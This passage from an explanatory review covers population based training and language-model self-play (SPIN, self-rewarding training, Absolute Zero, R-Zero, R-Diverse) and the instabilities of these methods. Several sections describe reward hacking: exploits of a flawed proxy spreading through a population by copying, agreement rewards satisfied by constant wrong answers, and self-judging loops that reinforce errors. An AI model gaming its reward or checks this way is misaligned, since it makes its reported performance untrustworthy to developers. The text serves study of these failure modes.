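Ranking discards both the absolute level of the scores and the size of the gaps between them. Under the 20% rule, if 40 learners are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the program still overwrites eight of them. Jaderberg and colleagues also tried a more cautious rule, under which a learner copies another only if a statistical test finds the other's recent scores significantly higher. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes a version that takes the size of the gaps into account by copying each learner with probability proportional to e^F, where F is its fitness.

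A toy example in "Population Based Training of Neural Networks" shows how copying can help. The true quality of a solution is 1.2 − x² − y², and two learners start at x = y = 0.9. One learner's training reward depends only on x and the other's only on y. Alone, each learner brings one number to zero and ends with a quality of 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. In PBT, the learner with the lower true quality copies the other's position every four steps, then improves the number that the other was not rewarded for improving. The pair reaches the maximum of 1.2, mostly because of the copying and only slightly because of the random changes in settings.

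### Gains from copying parameters and settings

Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with the same number of learners training independently with random settings. They tested UNREAL, an agent that learns extra prediction tasks alongside the main one, on 15 three-dimensional levels. With 40 learners, PBT raised the best agent's average from 93% to 106% of human performance. For FuN (Feudal Networks), an agent in which one part sets goals for another, the average on four Atari games rose from 147% to 181% with 80 learners. Small populations gained less, and with ten learners PBT scored below independent training on two of the four Atari games.

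"Population Based Training of Neural Networks" tested which part of the method mattered by running UNREAL with 20 learners on four levels and copying only the hyperparameters, only the weights, or both.

| Level | No copying | Settings only | Parameters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Water maze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
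| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Copying both weights and hyperparameters was the only approach that beat independent training on every level, probably because hyperparameters suit a particular stage of learning. For example, a low learning rate helps a policy that is nearly finished but slows one that still has much to learn.

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), Xu, Petrenko and colleagues applied the method to eight copies of a 4-billion-parameter language model that learned to solve logic puzzles. A program checked the answers. Fitness was accuracy on separate validation puzzles, and the table gives accuracy on a third set. "Best" means the learner with the highest validation accuracy.

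| Method | Good settings: mean | Good settings: best | Poor settings: mean | Poor settings: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 75.4% | 78.0% | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| Copying, settings never change | 77.7% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| Full method | 77.6% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

The best learner hardly improved with good settings. With poor settings, independent learners improved at first and then got much worse, and copying alone prevented most of the decline. Selection resembles repeated early stopping, because a learner past its peak copies the parameters of one that is still doing well. It can limit over-optimization in the same way, but only if the fitness measure reflects the decline, which a measure identical to a flawed training reward would not.

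### Thirty agents playing capture the flag

In the 2017 experiments, the training reward came from each game's score. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) let the rewards evolve too. They trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two each try to carry the other team's flag to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

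An agent takes 4,500 actions per match, so a single win or loss at the end says little about which of them helped. Agents that trained by self-play on the result alone learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent an internal reward for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, which sends that player back to base. There are two objectives:

inner objective = expected discounted sum of w(event)

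outer objective = probability that the agent's team wins

Reinforcement learning changes the policy to raise the first quantity, while PBT changes the weights w and settings such as the learning rate to raise the second. The weights started at random sizes, positive for helpful events and negative for harmful ones.

The program periodically compared each agent with another chosen at random. From their Elo ratings, it estimated how often two copies of one would beat two copies of the other. According to the paper's methods section, the "losing agent" copied the better one if its win probability was below 70%. Taken literally, this rule would make evenly matched agents copy each other. The intended rule was probably that an agent copied one that would beat it at least 70% of the time, which requires a lead of about 74 rating points per agent. The agent copied the policy, the internal rewards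 and the settings. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again.

The rewards changed over 450,000 games. Early on, they gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opposing team doubled. The agents defended their home base more often toward the end, which is consistent with the larger penalty.

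A separate test gives some evidence that the evolved rewards helped. Pairs of agents collected flags on new maps without opponents. Agents from a population trained on the game's standard points scored 14 flags per match, and agents trained the same way but with evolved rewards scored 23. But this test measures navigation and teamwork rather than winning.

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, saw a similar shift in a population of 32 simulated soccer agents. They rewarded players for moving toward the ball, which helps beginners but leads both teammates to chase it. When agents were selected for winning, this reward soon became less important relative to the others, and teammates spread out and made more long passes. An agent copies another if its estimated win rate against that agent is below 47%.

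### Why the match result keeps internal rewards in check

A random change might make the reward for picking up a flag so large that an agent neglects to carry flags home. Its internal reward would rise, but it would lose matches and eventually copy a better agent's policy and reward weights. Selection removes this kind of reward hacking without anyone having to notice it. An agent also can't become fitter by having larger reward weights, because internal reward doesn't count toward its rating.

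This works because the rules of the game determine the winner exactly and stay the same while the internal rewards change. It also requires some agent in the population to play better than the others. A fault that all 30 agents share does not lower any agent's rating. Elo ratings from self-play have the same limit.

If the outer criterion were a flawed proxy, such as the score of an exploitable reward model, selection would favor internal rewards that encourage exploiting it, and copying would spread the exploit quickly. Suppose one of 40 learners under the 2017 rule finds an exploit that always puts it at the top. Each of the eight learners that copy in a round has a one-in-eight chance of copying it, so on average two learners have the exploit after one round, four after two and eight after three. After that, all eight copies in each round contain the exploit, and the whole population has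 it after about seven rounds. A score that is high only by luck is less dangerous because copying the learner's parameters does not reproduce the luck.

Jaderberg and colleagues came closest to testing selection on a proxy in a 2017 experiment with image generators. They used the Inception score, which rates images by how a trained classifier responds to them. They selected learners with one classifier and reported results with another, because selection could have overfitted to the first. PBT raised the score used for selection from 6.39 to 6.80 and the reported score from 6.45 to 6.89. The gain therefore wasn't specific to one classifier, but both scores use the same method and may share its flaws.

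### How the agents compared with people

Jaderberg and colleagues held tournaments with 40 people experienced in such games. People and agents played in random teams on maps that neither had seen. Teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two people. Synced (2019) reports ratings of 1600 for the agents, 1300 for strong human players and 1050 for average ones. In this system a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings, so two agents should beat two strong players about 97% of the time.

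Two professional game testers then looked for weaknesses. On a single fixed map, they learned the agents' preferred routes and could win consistently after six hours of practice. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3% after twelve hours.

Some of the agents' advantage came from faster reactions and more accurate tagging. They responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their tags hit, compared with 48%. To make the comparison fairer, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, trained agents that saw the game with a 267-millisecond delay. Strong human players won 21% of games against these agents.

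### Settings that pay off too early

Selection on recent performance can overwrite a learner that would do better later. Suppose one learner scores 5 after the first round and stays there, while another scores 4 and would reach 8 after the third. If the program compares them after every round, it overwrites the second learner before it can overtake the first.

The learning rate is especially vulnerable to selection for short-term gains. Lowering it often raises the score immediately, because the policy settles into the best behavior it has found so far, but it also makes the policy less likely to find something better. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training.

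Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (MF-PBT), measured the damage on five simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid run. They trained 32 learners with PPO and applied PBT selection every million steps. "Independent" learners kept their random initial settings and never copied one another. The table shows the best learner's score after 50 million and 1 billion steps, summarized over seven runs. MF-PBT is the method the paper introduces.

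| Task | Independent, 50M | PBT, 50M | Independent, 1B | PBT, 1B | MF-PBT, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

After 50 million steps, PBT was ahead of independent training on three tasks. After a billion steps, it was ahead only on Hopper, by a small margin. On Walker2D, PBT gained 48 points over the last 950 million steps, while independent training's score more than doubled.

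MF-PBT divides the 32 learners into four groups of eight, which select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. The slowest group goes through only 20 rounds of selection in a billion steps, so learners that improve slowly at first have time to catch up. Learners can also copy from other groups. If a learner in a faster group falls behind one in a slower group, it copies that learner's parameters and settings. A learner in a slower group that falls behind one in a faster group copies only the parameters, which keeps settings that favor short-term gains out of the slower groups. Doulazmi and colleagues got worse results when learners copied settings in both directions.

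Much of the benefit comes from selecting less often. Most versions of ordinary PBT with a longer interval also beat independent training, but the best interval was 50 million steps for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah. MF-PBT did about as well as the best single interval or better, so the developer doesn't have to guess which interval to use.

### When to stop a population

Developers usually stop after a fixed amount of training. The capture-the-flag agents trained for 2 billion steps, and Xu and colleagues gave each puzzle learner 66 hours. With a population, a better rule could in principle be to stop when no learner is still improving. If many learners with different parameters and settings have all stalled, little further improvement is probably possible. In a game, measuring improvement requires a fixed opponent, because the population's average win rate against itself is always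 50%. Jaderberg and colleagues set one scripted bot's rating to 1000 for this kind of comparison.

Copying weakens the rule because it makes the learners alike. Suppose each of 32 learners has a 10% chance of finding an available improvement in some period. If the learners are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9³², or about 3%. If copying has made them so similar that they succeed or fail together, the chance is 90%, and a stalled population is hardly better evidence than a single stalled run.

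In each of the two 2017 populations whose family trees Jaderberg and colleagues published, every final learner descended from a single initial one. Under the 20% rule, even 40 equally good learners with randomly varying scores would all share one ancestor after roughly 130 rounds. Doulazmi and colleagues also found that when all learners had the same fixed settings, PBT still did worse on some tasks than learners that never copied, so losing diversity does harm even when PBT can't select settings that favor short-term gains.

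Training can plateau even when better policies exist. In one Humanoid run, PBT stopped improving after 340 million steps, while an MF-PBT run on the same task was still finding better policies much later. The task has local optima, such as running on one leg, and a policy that leaves one scores lower before it can score higher.

Xu and colleagues try to preserve diversity by replacing a learner only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best by more than a set margin. If it trails by less, it keeps its parameters, though its settings may change. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) instead restarts the population and gives half of it new random parameters. It chooses many of the new starting settings based on the best result eventually reached by any learner that started with similar settings. If the restarted learners plateau at the same score as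 before, that is better evidence that training is finished, though only by the measure used for selection.

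## Language models that train against themselves

In capture the flag, the rules determine the winner no matter how the agents' internal rewards change. No such rule determines which of two essays is better, and a math problem that a language model invents comes without an answer key. Self-play for language models therefore has to supply the tasks, the judgments or both. The main designs differ in what they hold fixed while the model changes.

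| Method | What moves with the model | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | The rejected answers | The preferred answers, from a dataset |
| Self-rewarding training | The answers and the judge | The wording of the scoring instructions |
| Absolute Zero | The difficulty of the tasks | The answer key, from running code |
| R-Zero | The difficulty of the tasks and the answer key | The rule for counting votes |

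### Telling the data from the previous version

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) starts with a model that has already learned to imitate a set of example answers. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, then repeat two steps. The current version πₜ answers prompts from the dataset, and training makes the dataset's answer y more likely relative to the model's own answer y′. The loss is log(1 + e^−m), where

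m = λ log[π(y|x)/πₜ(y|x)] − λ log[π(y′|x)/πₜ(y′|x)]

This is DPO with the dataset's answer always preferred and the reference model replaced after every round. With a fixed reward, such resets let a policy drift without limit. In SPIN they don't, because the data fix the destination. If p is the probability of an answer in the data, the best policy in the next round satisfies

πₜ₊₁ ∝ πₜ (p/πₜ)^(1/λ), and therefore πₜ₊₁/p ∝ (πₜ/p)^(1 − 1/λ)

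With λ = 2, each round halves the remaining gap in log-odds between the model and the data. If the data contain "wedding" 80% of the time and the model starts at 50%, the model moves to 67%, 74% and 77%, and never passes 80%. With λ below 0.5, under the formula, the model overshoots by more each round. Chen and colleagues note that a larger λ makes training more stable as the model nears the data.

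A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 prompts raised its average on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about 1 point together. Training the model further to imitate the dataset added less than 1 point, so the comparison with the model's own answers contributed to the gain.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits how good the model can become. They describe the target as human data, but the dialogues came from OpenAI's Turbo models, so SPIN was training its model to match another language model.

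### The model as its own judge

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed target. Llama 2 70B was first trained on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 example evaluations. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them from 0 to 5, following fixed instructions. DPO then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. The improved model wrote and judged the next round's answers.

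The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, was 9.94% before self-rewarding, 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. Its rankings of answers also moved closer to people's rankings. It did not improve in mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

A model that judges its own answers can reward its own misconceptions. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call this a self-confirming loop in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, and warn that it reinforces the mistakes the model is most confident about. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a follow-up, Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also evaluates its own judgments so that the judge keeps improving. The same model writes the answers, judges them and evaluates the judgments, so the added step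 brings in no outside information.

### Setting tasks at the edge of ability

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a small Python program and an input, and Python runs them to obtain the output. The solver sees part of this information and must work out the rest, such as the output. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

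If a share s of the solver's attempts succeed, the proposer earns 1 − s, except that it earns nothing when every attempt fails. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes this as a common reward in such systems, whether the checker is Python or the proof checker Lean. For a task that the solver gets right with probability p, the proposer's average reward over n attempts is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The second term removes the reward for tasks that no attempt solved. With eight attempts, the expected reward is highest at p = 26%. The proposer's reward is relative to the solver's current ability, because a program that earns 0.75 against a weak solver earns 0 once the solver always gets it right.

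When a model uses the same parameters to set and solve tasks, whether it can gain by failing them depends on how training assigns credit, as with two-attempt rewards. Absolute Zero credits an answer only for being correct, so it never rewards the model for answering wrong on purpose.

As Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *R-Diverse*, R-Zero (2025) trains two copies of a model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. It has no checker, so the solver answers each question several times and its most common answer becomes the answer key. If a share s of the answers match the key, the challenger's reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s, minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The solver then gets a reward of 1 for matching the key.

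Suppose the right answer is 15, but the solver answers 12 in four of eight attempts and its other answers differ from one another. The challenger gets the highest possible reward, and the solver learns to answer 12.

### Gains when a program checks the answers

The strongest case for self-play comes from tasks with a reliable checker. Absolute Zero used no human-written problems, yet its best model averaged 1.8 points more on coding and math than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of selected examples. The gains for its coding models grew with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Training on self-made code tasks also raised the math averages of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points, compared with an average gain of only 0.65 for models trained on human-collected coding problems.

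A formal verifier is an even stricter check. In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to propose program specifications and then, as solver, write programs that provably meet them. The proposer earns a reward only when exactly one of the solver's attempts passes the verifier. A task joins the pool only if it is novel and the solver has solved it at least once.

Accuracy on one benchmark rose from 26.6% to 81.5%, 15.8 points above an earlier self-play method. The benchmark's own problems served as the starting tasks, so the gain partly reflects practice on the test. On two other benchmarks, the model reached 36.2% and 17.2%. Yang reports single training runs, and in the main run the proposer always started from the original problems, so the result doesn't show that self-made tasks can keep generating useful new ones.

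A checker ensures that answers are correct but doesn't ensure that the questions are worthwhile. Yang had to filter out specifications that almost any program would satisfy. Zhao and colleagues found that a Llama model trained with their method sometimes produced worrying chains of thought, which a test of the final answer doesn't penalize.

Chen and colleagues rank the signals in their survey, with proof checkers at the top, followed by program tests, learned judges and, at the bottom, a model's own confidence. They find that self-improvement tends to be stronger with signals nearer the top, though they call this a qualitative pattern. Research has also concentrated on signals near the top. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found that most self-play studies cover areas with checkable answers.

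### Collapse on a fixed set of tasks

Training can be unstable even when grading is reliable. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models on competitive programming problems, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. The models learned from their own programs but did not set the tasks. In one 200-step run, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps and then fell almost to zero.

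The training reward itself collapsed, unlike in over-optimization. The tasks and grading were fixed, so a moving standard can't have caused the collapse. According to Lin, training narrowed the policy around a few patterns that had earned reward and overwrote its broader programming ability.

Lin then did ten 20-step runs in a row, each starting from the previous run's result. With early stopping, the program carried forward the best version from each run and ended the next run three steps after the step at which the previous one had peaked.

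| Training, 7-billion-parameter model | Mean final accuracy | 95% interval | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic policy gradient | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| Basic, with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO, with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

GRPO kept more of the gains from one run to the next, but accuracy within each run still fell about 17 points from its peak, as it did with the basic method. In one repetition, even GRPO with early stopping ended at zero.

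A KL penalty did not help. In a separate series of three 50-step runs, accuracy ended at 8% with the penalty and 22% without it. Lin suggests that the penalty held each new run close to the degraded model from the previous run, which is a danger of resetting the reference after the model has degraded. However, single measurements in these experiments are noisy. A version that Lin counts as collapsed scored 41% at the start of a new run before dropping to zero.

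### Problems that only look different

Tasks can become repetitive when the model also writes them. Li and colleagues found that R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training while actual repetition rose, both within iterations and between them. The penalty compares only the wording of questions in the same batch. The challenger, which writes the questions, can avoid it by returning to an old type of problem later, much as self-play in games can cycle through old strategies. It can also reword a puzzle about chickens and rabbits as one about cars and wheels that needs the same calculation.

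Their method, R-Diverse, translates each question into a Python program with generic variable names and compares the programs instead of the wording. It also stores questions from earlier iterations and mixes some back into the solver's training. The table shows averages on seven math benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.58 | 49.18 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.42 | 52.68 |
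| R-Zero, three iterations | 49.07 | 54.69 |
| R-Diverse, three iterations | 50.68 | 55.40 |
| R-Diverse, five iterations | 52.59 | 56.46 |

R-Zero did better here than Absolute Zero despite having no checker, perhaps because it trained on math while Absolute Zero trained on code. A loop without a checker can evidently produce real gains at first. But R-Zero typically stalled or got worse after the third iteration, whereas R-Diverse still scored higher at the fifth than it had earlier. R-Diverse still uses the majority vote as its answer key, so even with more varied questions it can learn a wrong answer that wins the vote.

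### Rounds that add nothing new

Five iterations may be too few to reveal a decline. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 iterations. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at iteration 4 and began to decline clearly at iteration 9. Four common warning signs, including reward variance and variety of wording, fluctuated but did not reveal the decline.

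Wang and colleagues instead measure how much each round's text differs from the last. They fit a small language model to the questions and answers of round t − 1 and compute how surprising it finds each text, as the average negative log-probability per token. The "learnable information gain" is

Cₜ = average surprise at round t − average surprise at round t − 1

If the small model fits the old text perfectly, its average surprise at that text is the entropy H(old), and its surprise at the new text is H(new) plus the divergence between the two. The gain is therefore

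Cₜ = D(new‖old) + H(new) − H(old)

The gain reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues propose stopping when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds, and they report the same pattern for five other methods. Yu and colleagues saw similar timing when two math models trained on their own answers. Over three iterations, the smaller model's score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger model's rose from 45.3 to 50.6. Further training brought little improvement or did harm.

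A gain near zero suggests that the loop is repeating itself, but a positive gain doesn't show that the model is learning anything true. Nonsense would also produce a positive gain, because the small model would predict it poorly. A loop that alternates between two old sets of problems would too, because the formula compares each round only with the previous one.

### Which tasks enter the training pool

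In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated two uses of a checker, filtering tasks and rewarding answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write Python programs and predict their output. When the filter was on, a task entered the training pool only if its program ran without error and gave the same output twice.

The solver was rewarded based on either the true output or agreement, measured as the share of its 16 answers that matched. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed, with failure judged against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. The researchers repeated the experiment in a toy language where every valid program outputs exactly one integer. Accuracy before training was about 14% in Python and 53% in the toy language.

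| Filter | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

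In this study, training stayed stable with the filter on, even when the solver's reward came only from agreement, but every version failed in Python without the filter, including the one that rewarded true outputs. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites the study for the claim that collapse is the default when either the filter or the link between reward and reality fails, but the results support this only for the filter.

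The rewards failed for different reasons. With the agreement reward, the easiest way to score was to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, the reward was close to its maximum and accuracy was close to zero. With true outputs, the pool filled with programs whose output changed from one run to the next, which made the answer key unreliable. The toy language has no such programs, and a solver rewarded for true outputs in that language stayed near its starting accuracy without the filter.

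The filter runs every program, so the loop gets outside information before it computes any reward. The experiment shows that this information can be enough when it is used only to decide which tasks to admit, but not that a loop can do without it.

A filter must be strict to work. In runs that used the agreement reward, Pu and colleagues let a fixed share of failing programs through the filter. Final accuracy was still 65% when that share was 20%, but only 0.4% when it was 40%. Even with the strict filter, learning stalled late in training, when fewer than 1% of proposed tasks entered the pool. Letting through 5% of failing programs after step 150 led to an accuracy of 48% by step 500, compared with 69% under the strict filter. Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside instead.

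### Stopping with a fixed test

A held-out test is a set of questions with known answers that the model never trains on. The developer measures accuracy after each round, keeps the best version, and stops after a few rounds without improvement. Because the questions and answers never change, scores from different rounds are comparable.

The model's own reward usually isn't comparable across training. In Absolute Zero, the tasks get harder as the solver improves. If the proposer keeps finding tasks the solver gets right 26% of the time, the solver's average reward stays at 0.26 whether it is weak or strong. Under an agreement reward, the score can approach its maximum while accuracy falls to zero. In self-rewarding training, the judge changes, so a 4 in the first round and a 4 in the third may reflect different quality. Yuan and colleagues used an outside model, Claude 2, to decide when to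 stop each round.

SPIN is a partial exception because its target is fixed. Each round starts with the new and old versions identical, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Once the model matches the data, no update can lower the average loss further. If training no longer reduces the loss on held-out dataset answers, the model may have reached the target, but the loss doesn't measure how good the target is.

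A held-out test also has to cover the skills being trained. When Pu and colleagues let through 40% of failing programs, accuracy on a broad mixture of tasks was 32.9%, slightly above the 31.3% before training, even though the model could no longer do the task it had practiced. The test has to be run during training, too. In Lin's 20-step runs, the collapse typically began around step 17, so a developer who tested only at the end would have found out too late to prevent it.

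Small changes in the score may be due to chance. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. Choosing the best of many versions also favors lucky ones, so the developer needs a second set of questions, unused until the end, to test the chosen version. For essays and other work without fixed answers, the closest substitute for an answer key is a panel of people or a frozen outside judge, though a frozen judge has its own biases.
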